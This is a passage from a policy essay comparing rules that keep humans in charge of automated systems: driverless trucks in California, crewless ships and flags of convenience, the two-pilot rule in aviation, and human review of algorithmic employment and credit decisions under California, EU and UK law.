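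Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV put the cost at $5.8 million, while the union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million in the first year and the total at almost $576 million. The union's estimate includes what companies would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. If that estimate is right, it also roughly measures the investment that the ban had been keeping out. Even $288 million is less than 0.01% of California's yearly output, so the ban mattered much more to the truck developers than to the state.

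The figures for jobs are vaguer. The complaint says that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 truck drivers in California. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the union's figure as around 400,000 people. According to the union, the DMV claimed that no jobs would be lost. That may be true in a first year when every truck has a safety driver, but it can't be true for long if the trucks succeed, because most of the saving comes from not paying drivers.

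The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. If the union wins, the old ban will probably return, which is stricter than the presence requirement the union had asked the legislature for. The ban might not last, because the DMV could carry out the missing study and readopt the same rules.

Politics may matter more than the lawsuit. Newsom's term ends in January 2027. *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, March 2026) described driverless trucks as a litmus test for the Democrats hoping to succeed him, several of whom indicated they would slow the technology down. One of them, Xavier Becerra, promised to reverse the DMV's rules if elected. The union cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. The legislature has twice passed bills requiring a human operator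 on board, so a governor willing to sign one could bring the requirement into force even though Texas has none.

### Other states and Congress

Other states have also considered keeping a person in the cab. Kentucky legalised self-driving vehicles in 2024, over its governor's veto, but required a human driver in those above 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026. Aguiar-Curry's bills also used a fixed date, but covered a much longer period. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters have backed bills that would require a human operator.

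DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes California's long ban partly to union objections about jobs. Union strength varies by state, so state laws may continue to differ for political reasons even where the economics are the same.

Federal rules used to require a person in the cab indirectly. When a truck breaks down, its driver has to put warning triangles on the road, which an empty truck can't do. This rule could have kept a person in every cab in the country, although nobody had written it for that purpose. In December 2024 the federal trucking regulator refused to let driverless trucks use warning lights on the cab instead, but in October 2025 it gave Aurora a temporary waiver.

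Congress could also take the decision away from the states. In July 2025 Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would let driverless trucks cross state lines with nobody on board and override state laws that require a human. Jenkins reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (August 2026) that states were still writing their own rules without federal ones. A federal override would end a California requirement for a human on board even if no truck or company left the state.

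Since 1994, federal law has barred states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, but it lets them regulate safety. A state that wants a driver in the cab would have to defend the rule in court as a safety measure, even if its legislators were thinking mainly about jobs. That defence will get harder if driverless trucks turn out to be safer than those driven by people.

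## Ship and airline crews: two industries that can cross borders, with different results

For about a century, shipowners have avoided their own countries' crewing rules by registering their ships elsewhere. A cargo ship can dock in Los Angeles with a crew hired under Liberian law, whereas a truck has to obey California's rules while it is on California's roads. Airlines also cross borders and would like to spend less on crew, but large airliners everywhere still fly with two pilots.

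### How a shipowner picks a flag

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, whose law applies on board wherever the ship sails. That law covers how many crew members the ship must carry, which nationalities the owner may hire and how the owner must treat the crew. Traditional maritime countries reserved many crew jobs for their own citizens. An open register, or flag of convenience, accepts foreign-owned ships and lets their owners hire crew from almost anywhere.

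Suppose a Greek company buys a bulk carrier and registers it in another country, the flag state. Its lawyers set up a company to own the ship, often in the flag state, and apply to the register. A private firm that inspects ships, called a classification society, issues the safety certificates on the flag state's behalf. The owner pays a fee and a yearly tax based on the ship's size, and paints the new home port on the stern. The ship may never visit that port, and the owner's staff stay in Athens. The UN's law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but doesn't define one.

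Most of the world's shipping now uses this arrangement. The three largest registers, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together hold about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* lists only 789 ships under the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's.

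Changing flag can save shipowners a lot of money. In 2011 the US Maritime Administration compared American-flag ships, which must hire mostly American crews, with similar ships under foreign flags. Crew cost about $13,700 a day on the American ships and $2,600 on the foreign ones, a difference of about $4 million a year per ship. American wages are high, so owners from other countries save less. But changing flag costs very little and loses owners hardly any customers, unlike the dispatch firm's move abroad.

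Some governments responded by loosening their rules. By 1987, Norway had lost much of its fleet to foreign flags. That year it opened a second register that let owners pay foreign sailors by the standards of their home countries. Many ships came back, but on terms close to the ones that had drawn them away. Denmark did much the same a year later. The United States kept its crewing rules and pays owners roughly $5 million a year for each of 60 ships to stay under the American flag and be available to the military.

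American crewing rules have survived much better on coastal routes. Under the Jones Act of 1920, only American-flag ships with mostly American crews may carry goods between US ports, so an owner who changes flag loses the business. Customers pay higher freight rates as a result, and some send their goods by truck or train instead. The rule has still lasted more than a century, even though American sailors cost no less on these routes than in foreign trade.

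### Inspections in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its entire cargo of oil. France could not rely on Liberia to keep such ships safe, but it could inspect the ones that came into its ports. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed to share this work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 members. Other regions set up similar groups.

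An inspector checks the ship's certificates and equipment, the crew's qualifications and their living conditions, and can detain the ship until the owner fixes serious faults. The Paris group's inspectors detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and about 4% in 2024, when they carried out more than 16,000 inspections. The rate fell even though the group began concentrating on riskier ships in 2011. Better ships probably explain some of the fall, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from inspections.

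A ship that earns $20,000 a day loses $100,000 if it is detained for five days, not counting repairs. The Paris group also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists according to their ships' records, and its members inspect ships from badly rated flags more often. A flag's good reputation therefore saves shipowners money, which can push registers to become stricter.

Lloyd's List reports that Panama was on the Paris grey list in 2025, while it was setting age limits and removing ships of the "shadow fleet", which carry oil in breach of sanctions. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that Panama has since returned to the white list, partly by screening new ships more carefully and checking risky ones before they reached European ports. It lost about 5% of its tonnage in the process but still has about 15% of the market.

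The Maritime Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization adopted in 2006 and which took effect in 2013, extended port inspections to working conditions. It entitles sailors to a written contract, regular pay, medical care, a paid journey home and at least ten hours' rest in any 24. Its most useful provision for this purpose bars members from treating ships from countries that haven't ratified it more favourably than ships from countries that have, so a country can't attract shipowners by staying out.

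The labour organisation had adopted dozens of earlier conventions on sailors, but a flag state could avoid most of them by not ratifying. Liberia was the first country to ratify this convention, and the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama all joined before any member of the EU. More than 100 countries have now ratified it. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flags on 19 measures such as inspection results and treaties ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one bad mark. Shipowners chose the measures, but the result is consistent with Panama's efforts to protect its reputation.

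The repair did not cover everything that owners had escaped. Under the convention, owners can still hire the cheapest qualified crew, and the basic wage it recommends for an experienced sailor is only $690 a month in 2026, so most of the $4 million saving is still available. Inspectors also can't board ships that avoid their ports, as much of the shadow fleet does. Some ships sail under registrations that the supposed flag state never issued. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes new international work on guidelines to prevent this.

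### A captain who may work ashore

Shipping rules have traditionally assumed that a ship has people on board. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships that can operate by themselves or by remote control. Under the code, each ship should have a human master, or captain, who is responsible for it however it operates and has "the means to intervene when necessary". The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is.

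The code therefore allows a ship to sail with no one aboard, but it still requires that humans have the authority to stop it and that a human be answerable for it. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time, and a new one should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. Remote operators should be able to interpret what the system is doing, check its decisions and override it.

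da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns that a master can hold the office without the information or time needed to command. A master in Rotterdam whose satellite link fails near Singapore can't intervene, whatever the certificate says. The law of the sea also requires masters to help people in danger, and a ship with nobody on board can do that only if its designers have equipped it for the job. Da Luz suggests testing such situations, including failed attempts to override the system, instead of counting voyages that ended safely.

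The savings from crewless ships depend heavily on how many ships one team monitors. Suppose staffing a control desk around the clock takes five people who each cost $120,000 a year, or $600,000 in total. A foreign-flag crew at $2,600 a day costs about $950,000 a year. If the team monitors one ship, the owner saves $350,000 a year, but if it monitors six, the saving is $850,000 a ship. Sensors, satellite links and repair crews in port would offset some of the saving. An owner with an American crew could save $4 million just by changing flag, so cheap labour has probably reduced the incentive to build crewless ships.

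The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but each flag state decides whether to apply it and how many people a ship needs. The code also allows one control centre to serve several ships, so flag states could compete by letting one team handle more ships. A mandatory version would give port inspectors a common standard to enforce, as the labour convention did.

That version is still years away. When *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) described the plan, mandatory rules were due in January 2028. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) now gives July 2030 as the deadline for adoption and January 2032 for entry into force. Before then, governments are supposed to gather experience with the voluntary code, and the plan for this was on the agenda for December 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*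 records that several delegations thought even 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036.

Some governments and unions wanted a strong human role from the start. The Netherlands, Spain and Britain supported Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), as did international federations of ships' captains and transport workers. The transport workers' federation is now campaigning for a similar role for airline pilots.

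### Where the two-pilot rule comes from

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and every commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). American rules require at least two on every flight by a large airline. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets the worldwide minimum. For commercial passenger or cargo flights at night or on instruments, its standards allow a single pilot only in a small propeller aircraft with nine seats or fewer. Airliners nearly always fly on instruments, so this amounts to a two-pilot rule for them.

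An airline can't escape these rules by changing an aircraft's registration. Leasing companies register many aircraft in places such as Ireland and Bermuda, but the country that licensed the airline remains responsible for how it operates. Moving the whole airline is harder, because agreements between governments usually reserve international routes for airlines owned by their own citizens.

Airlines can still look abroad for cheaper labour to some extent. In 2013 the low-cost airline Norwegian applied to fly to the United States through an Irish subsidiary, and unions on both sides of the Atlantic accused it of using a flag of convenience to hire crew on Asian contracts. American regulators took three years to approve the application. The dispute was about pay and contracts, and each aircraft would still have had two pilots.

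### What one pilot in cruise would save

On a long flight, an airline usually carries a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns sleeping. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one could rest while the other flies alone. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval between 2019 and 2022. Flying with a single pilot for the whole flight would be a later step.

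If a pilot costs $250 an hour, using two pilots instead of three on a 12-hour flight would save the airline $3,000, or $10 for each of 300 passengers. For an aircraft that made 350 such flights a year, the saving would be about $1 million. The bank UBS has estimated that flying with one pilot for the whole flight would save about $15 billion a year worldwide.

Under present European rules the airline would save much less. Two pilots may normally be on duty for at most 13 hours, and a third pilot with a proper bunk can extend this to 16. A 12-hour flight requires more than 13 hours of duty once preparation is included, so the airline would still need the third pilot even if one pilot could legally fly alone. In a study for EASA, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found no sign that regulators planned to change these limits. They therefore expected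 no economic benefit, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

### The European safety study

Rutten and colleagues asked whether one pilot alone during cruise could be as safe as two. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, where pilots worked alone for up to two and a half hours. They concluded that no one could currently demonstrate equal safety.

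One problem is noticing when the pilot falls ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague takes 90 seconds on average to notice, and sensors are not yet as good, especially when the pilot is confused but still conscious. Software that looks for unusual control inputs also works badly in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time.

The resting pilot can't take over immediately. People may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the experimental procedure barred the returning pilot from making decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment found this rule hard to follow during an emergency. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in.

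The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport and corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could replace a colleague in every situation.

The study did not show that flying with one pilot in cruise is inherently more dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't shared details of some planned systems, so the researchers couldn't assess how much those would help. EASA likewise limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs. It wants new "smart cockpit" technology to be proven in flights with two pilots first. In January 2025 the agency had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

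Having two pilots in the cockpit doesn't guarantee that both are awake. European rules already let one pilot nap there for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of about 7,200 pilots questioned by a pilots' group, the European Cockpit Association, had experienced "microsleeps". Manufacturers could use this finding to argue for longer planned rest, but it is also a reason not to leave a tired pilot alone, with nobody in the next seat to notice a microsleep.

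### Who wants the change

Airbus says the idea would let crews organise their time better and rest more. AviTrader describes conflict among airlines and a growing backlash from pilots. Cathay Pacific worked with Airbus on the concept but had not committed to using it when Reuters reported the project in 2021. Writing after the European study, Dubois expects in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly will remain at the research stage for years.

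Pilots' unions oppose flying with fewer than two pilots. Their international federation, IFALPA, has told ICAO that automation can make two pilots safer but can't compensate for the loss of one. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation brought cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers into the pilots' campaign. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' leader, warning that "one pilot means no backup". The unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, but the European study largely supports them on this point.

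### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from comparing different rules. Shipping lost its rules on sailors' nationality and pay, while aviation has kept a rule on the number of pilots. Airlines can also look abroad for cheaper crew, as the Norwegian case showed, but the legal differences between the two industries are still large.

| | Cargo ships | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the crew size | The flag state | The country that licensed the airline |
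| Worldwide minimum | Enough people to operate safely, with no fixed number | In practice, two pilots |
| Foreign craft passing through | The coastal state can't impose its own crewing rules | The country can refuse craft below the worldwide minimum |
| Foreign craft arriving | Ports can set conditions, but for decades few did | The airline needs the government's permission |

A flight from Singapore to London crosses many countries, and any of them could object to it having only one pilot. A ship on the same journey can pass most of those countries' coasts without meeting their crewing rules.

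Shipping offers the best evidence that access to routes and ports matters. American owners registered their ships abroad for foreign trade but kept American crews on coastal routes, where they couldn't get the business without them. Working conditions improved under a convention that port inspectors could enforce on ships of every flag. Both comparisons are within shipping, so differences between ships and aircraft can't explain the results.

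Access is harder to separate from treaty standards, because each makes the other more useful. Earlier labour conventions did little when a flag state could decline to join. Inspectors need a common standard, or ships would face different demands in every port. The labour convention supplied both access rules and a common standard, as aviation law does for pilots.

Public fear probably helps the pilots. In a 2017 UBS survey, 54% of people said they were unlikely to fly on a plane without a pilot, and 17% said they would. EASA kept the European research project away from public events because the subject was so sensitive, according to Ferraiuolo (2025), *Final report on stakeholder engagement*. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because cargo jets need two pilots even though they carry no passengers, and cruise ships carrying thousands of people often sail under the flags of the Bahamas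 or Panama.

Accident costs are also consistent with the different results in the two industries. The US government values preventing a death at $13 million, so a crash that killed 300 people would cost $3.9 billion. If the airline saved $3,000 a flight, one extra crash in 1.3 million flights would cancel the benefit. Losing a ship with a crew of 20 would cost $260 million in lives. A saving of $4 million a year per ship would cover one extra loss every 65 years, and ships sink far less often than that. But big accidents don't always protect crew rules. The *Amoco Cadiz* disaster led to port inspections but did not bring owners back to their national flags.

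Insurers may matter too, since they could charge an airline more for flying with one pilot. No airline flies large jets this way, so there are no premiums or claims to compare. Existing evidence can't separate insurers' influence from that of accident costs.

Another reason for caution is that airlines can't yet buy a large airliner certified for one pilot in cruise, whereas shipowners could hire cheaper sailors immediately. The two-pilot rule has therefore never prevented airlines from using a product that was available to them. An older rule, which required a flight engineer as a third member of the cockpit crew on many airliners, did, and it was eventually dropped. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded, despite union opposition, that new jets could fly safely with two pilots, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared around the world.

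No airline had to move abroad for that to happen, because regulators accepted the new aircraft. The same could happen to the second pilot. In 2022 more than 40 countries, including Germany and Britain, asked ICAO to help make single-pilot flights safe. A worldwide minimum makes it hard for one country to undercut the others, but they can still lower it together.

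## Human review of decisions about workers and applicants

Some laws require a person to take part in firing, hiring or lending decisions. Governments could drop these laws even if no firm moves abroad, as they did with the requirement for a flight engineer. Moving seldom helps a firm avoid them, because they usually protect workers, applicants and borrowers regardless of where the firm has its offices. Britain has nevertheless loosened its rule, and the EU may follow, in both cases partly to help the economy compete. California, however, added a rule in 2026.

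### What California will require

California Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. It is the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The law's full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, including both AI and simple statistical models but not calculators or databases.

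Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes on each of three days. The employer breaks the law if it relies solely on the software. If it relies "primarily" on the software, a person must first corroborate the decision, using the scanner data or other evidence such as her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the software's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

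If the employer fires her, it must tell her in a separate, plain-language notice that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

The law doesn't define "primarily", which gives employers room to avoid its requirements. An employer that treats the software as a minor factor doesn't have to give the packer corroboration or a notice. But it may have to prove that the software was a minor factor, because the burden of proof shifts to the employer once someone shows that it used software to make the decision.

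The person who checks the decision may also use the same data as the software. For example, a supervisor who reads a worker's scanner log will find the same idle minutes and may never learn that the conveyor belt had stopped.

The human check applies only to discipline and firing, so it doesn't help job applicants. Employers and unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from management by algorithm. Some defence, space and aircraft work is exempt.

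### What changed after the 2025 veto

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a limit on using customer ratings, because he thought the ratings could help employers reward good workers. He didn't object to human review. The table compares the new law with the vetoed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025).

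| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before using software | Workers and job applicants | None |
| When the employer relies primarily on software | A person reviews the output and any other relevant information | A person must corroborate the decision, or the employer can't use the output |
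| Customer ratings | Can't be the only or main input | No specific limit |
| What a worker can request | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A description of the data |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Shifts to the employer once someone shows it used software |
| State's Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |

SB 947 has a stricter human review requirement than SB 7, but most of its other requirements are lighter. Under SB 7, a reviewer could let a decision stand after reading the output and finding no other relevant information. SB 947 requires the reviewer to find support for the decision.

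The legislature weakened the human review requirement during 2026. In June the bill still required the reviewer to investigate independently and protected contractors. An earlier draft would also have let workers sue for damages themselves, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

Leaving out contractors matters most for companies such as Uber and Lyft, which both opposed the bill. California generally treats their drivers as independent contractors, so the law probably won't help a driver whose account an algorithm closes.

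### The argument over cost

A coalition of business groups told the Assembly committee that SB 947 would raise costs for employers and consumers, lead to expensive lawsuits over small mistakes, and discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. In *Veto Request* (Choi, 2025), a Republican state senator complained that SB 7 covered low-risk software and decisions in which people already took part, yet let unions negotiate exemptions. After the veto, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, called for a more targeted approach that would keep California "a global leader in innovation". These arguments about cost and competitiveness are not evidence that employers would leave.

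The unions and their allies replied that employers could keep the software. *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a letter from a coalition that included the digital-rights group EFF, made this point about the first bill. Supporters of the second bill cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide alone. The survey came from ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with job applications, so it may not represent managers in general.

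The Assembly committee gives a better example of what a human check might catch. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so some lost bonuses. A person who watched the video could have seen whose fault it was.

The official estimate for SB 947 covers only the state's own costs. In May 2026, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) estimated that administering the bill would probably cost millions of dollars a year. The legislature later made enforcement optional.

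A rough calculation suggests that human review will cost employers little. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees makes 200 disciplinary decisions a year that rely primarily on software. If each takes two hours to check and an hour to document, at $60 an hour, the company spends $36,000 a year, or $36 per employee. That is less than 0.05% of payroll if the average employee costs $80,000. If it costs $5,000 to replace someone, the checks save more than they cost once they prevent eight mistaken firings a year. Checking may also delay a decision by a day or two, but that rarely matters.

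The penalty is also small, at $500 per violation. Each check in this example costs $180, so an employer that skips it saves money on average if the chance of a single penalty is below 36%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, so skipping checks is much riskier for a large employer. A quick check that finds support for everything would be safer for the employer than no check and cheaper than a proper one.

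CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, describes the law in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) as adding significant new obligations to the state's existing rules.

### California's rules for applicants and borrowers

Job applicants and borrowers in California have to rely on separate privacy rules, which businesses must follow by January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Ogletree, the rules cover decisions in areas including employment, finance, housing and education. People can opt out of an automated decision unless the business lets them appeal to someone who understands the software and has the authority to change the result. An employer can also refuse an opt-out if its hiring software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so an applicant may have no right to a human decision at all.

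The agency that wrote these rules narrowed them after businesses complained. California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) first estimated that the whole package, which also includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency then limited the rules on automated decisions to software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, this and other changes cut the package's estimated ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

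The part about automated decisions accounts for only $448 million of that. It affects an estimated 5,233 firms, so the average cost is about $8,600 per firm per year. This includes notices and requests for information as well as appeals. The agency put no dollar value on the benefits of this part.

CalChamber still predicted "significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy" and pointed to the agency's forecast of lost jobs. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* forecasts 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 but a gain of 358,000 in 2037, and says that some business may go to other states. But cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the package's cost, so these forecasts are a poor guide to how human review affects jobs.

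### Europe's Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, goes further for applicants and borrowers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automated refusal of a loan or a job can be such a decision. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

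Courts have made it harder to comply in name only. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled that Uber had used a mostly automated process to close drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, with little more than symbolic human involvement. Later that year, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily satisfy Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the score suggests.

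Fines for breaking Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Actual penalties have been much smaller. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million, partly over automated decisions about its riders, but Glovo stayed in Italy.

### Article 14 and the power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems in areas the Act considers high-risk, including hiring, firing and consumer credit. A provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires the employer or lender using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

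Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone have the authority to stop the system. This costs much less than having a person approve every rejection, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still require that approval.

Two other recent European laws provide for human involvement in decisions. Under a 2024 directive on platform work, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and this covers contractors as well as employees. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Under new consumer credit rules that apply from November 20, 2026, borrowers can ask for human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. The EU agreed on both laws before its recent push for competitiveness.

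### How Britain loosened its rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021 a government task force recommended abolishing the article, arguing that it made AI expensive and impractical for routine decisions. Most respondents to a later consultation opposed abolition, and ministers chose to rewrite the article instead.

Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let British firms make most significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the old exceptions. Firms must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These rules apply unless a human has "meaningful" involvement in the decision, a term ministers can define further.

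For many decisions, Britain has therefore replaced human approval with a right to human review afterwards, which can cost much less. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job and pays reviewers $40 an hour. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each application, the reviews cost $1,667. If software decides and ten rejected applicants request reviews that take 20 minutes each, the reviews cost $133. But this system can correct a mistake only if the applicant suspects one and asks for a review.

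The government expected the whole Act to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but the Act also covers matters such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data, so that figure is a poor measure of the value of automating more decisions.

### The EU's digital omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that complex digital rules were holding European companies back. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", which it promised would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The omnibus consists of two proposals, one for the AI Act and one mainly for data law.

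| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Postpone it for high-risk systems | Make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract |
| Effect on human review | Same duty, starting later | Fewer decisions would need a person in advance |
| Position in early December 2026 | Parliament and governments agreed on the delay in May 2026 | Apparently still under negotiation |

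Article 14 was due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2, 2026. Under the May agreement, it will apply to them from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028. The delay was partly about competitiveness, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow also weren't ready.

The change to Article 22 could last longer. To use the contract exception at present, a lender has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if its staff could make the same decision. The Commission's proposal would let the lender use the exception even then. Borrowers could still ask for human intervention afterwards, so the result would be closer to Britain's system.

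### Why moving the office doesn't help

A bank in Frankfurt can move its loan processing to Bangalore, but it must still follow Article 22 of the GDPR when it lends to people in Germany. The regulation also covers companies with no European office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU. A company in Austin that fires a packer in Fresno should expect California's law to apply. These rules work as conditions of access to a market, which for an employer is the local workforce.

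An employer could escape SB 947 only by moving the job itself. The company in the earlier example would save $36 per employee per year by moving, far too little to pay for severance and recruitment elsewhere. A warehouse that serves Los Angeles also has to be reasonably near the city.

Remote jobs are easier to move, and some employers have avoided hiring in a state because of a rule that was fairly cheap to follow. When Colorado began requiring salary ranges in job advertisements in 2021, some companies advertised remote jobs open to people anywhere in the country except Colorado. The state responded that employers with any staff in Colorado had to publish the salary even if they excluded Coloradans. Several other states, including California, later passed similar laws, so employers had fewer places to avoid publishing salaries.

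### Whether human review spreads abroad

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has explained why companies often follow European rules even outside Europe. She called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and a 2020 book of the same name. The effect depends on five conditions, which human review only partly meets.

| Bradford's condition | Human review in Europe |
|---|---|
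| A large market | Yes, about 450 million people |
| The capacity to enforce rules | Partly, with large possible fines but few cases about automated decisions |
| A preference for strict rules | Yes, though it has weakened |
| Targets that can't easily move | Mostly, since borrowers and most jobs stay put |
| Companies gain by using one standard everywhere | Usually not |

The last condition is the main obstacle. A carmaker may find it cheaper to build one model for every country, but a lender's software can easily send European applications to a person and process the others automatically. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year from the EU and 400,000 from elsewhere, and each review costs €2.50. Reviewing only the European applications costs €250,000 and reviewing all of them costs €1.25 million, and few lenders would spend the extra €1 million on reviews that no law requires.

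An internet company can easily separate its users by region. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which made it harder for them to claim rights under European law. Facebook couldn't do the same to its users in Europe.

The design features that Article 14 requires are more likely to spread. Once a software company has built an override button and a screen that explains the output, it saves little by removing them for American customers. Those customers might be able to review decisions without being required to.

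A rule can survive at home without spreading abroad, and firms have less reason to leave Europe if they can handle European cases separately. Suppose the same lender earns €1 million a year in Europe before paying for reviews. If lending there required it to review applications worldwide, the reviews would cost €1.25 million and it would do better to leave. If it can review only European applications, it pays €250,000 and does better to stay.

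### Products that arrived late in Europe

Technology companies do sometimes keep products out of Europe, usually for a limited time.

| Product | Approximate delay in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 4 months after the US and Britain | Privacy |
| Meta's Threads | 5 months after the US and Britain | Rules for the largest platforms |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 5 months after the US | Rules for the largest platforms |
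| Meta AI | 18 months after the US | Privacy, including the use of personal data for training |

These delays show that even very large companies will temporarily withhold a product from 450 million people if they think the legal risk is high enough. But none of the delays was about human review of decisions. The companies also had a reason to blame regulation, since they were lobbying to change it, and Apple needed time to add languages.

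Small companies may leave the market for good. In 2022 Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of them to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and the study measured the effect of the whole regulation, most of which does not concern automated decisions.

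Companies are also more likely to leave when a rule changes their whole business. Deliveroo left Spain in 2021 after a new law required delivery companies to employ their riders. Spain accounted for less than 2% of Deliveroo's orders by value, and employing every rider costs far more than reviewing a few closed accounts.

### Pressure on lawmakers

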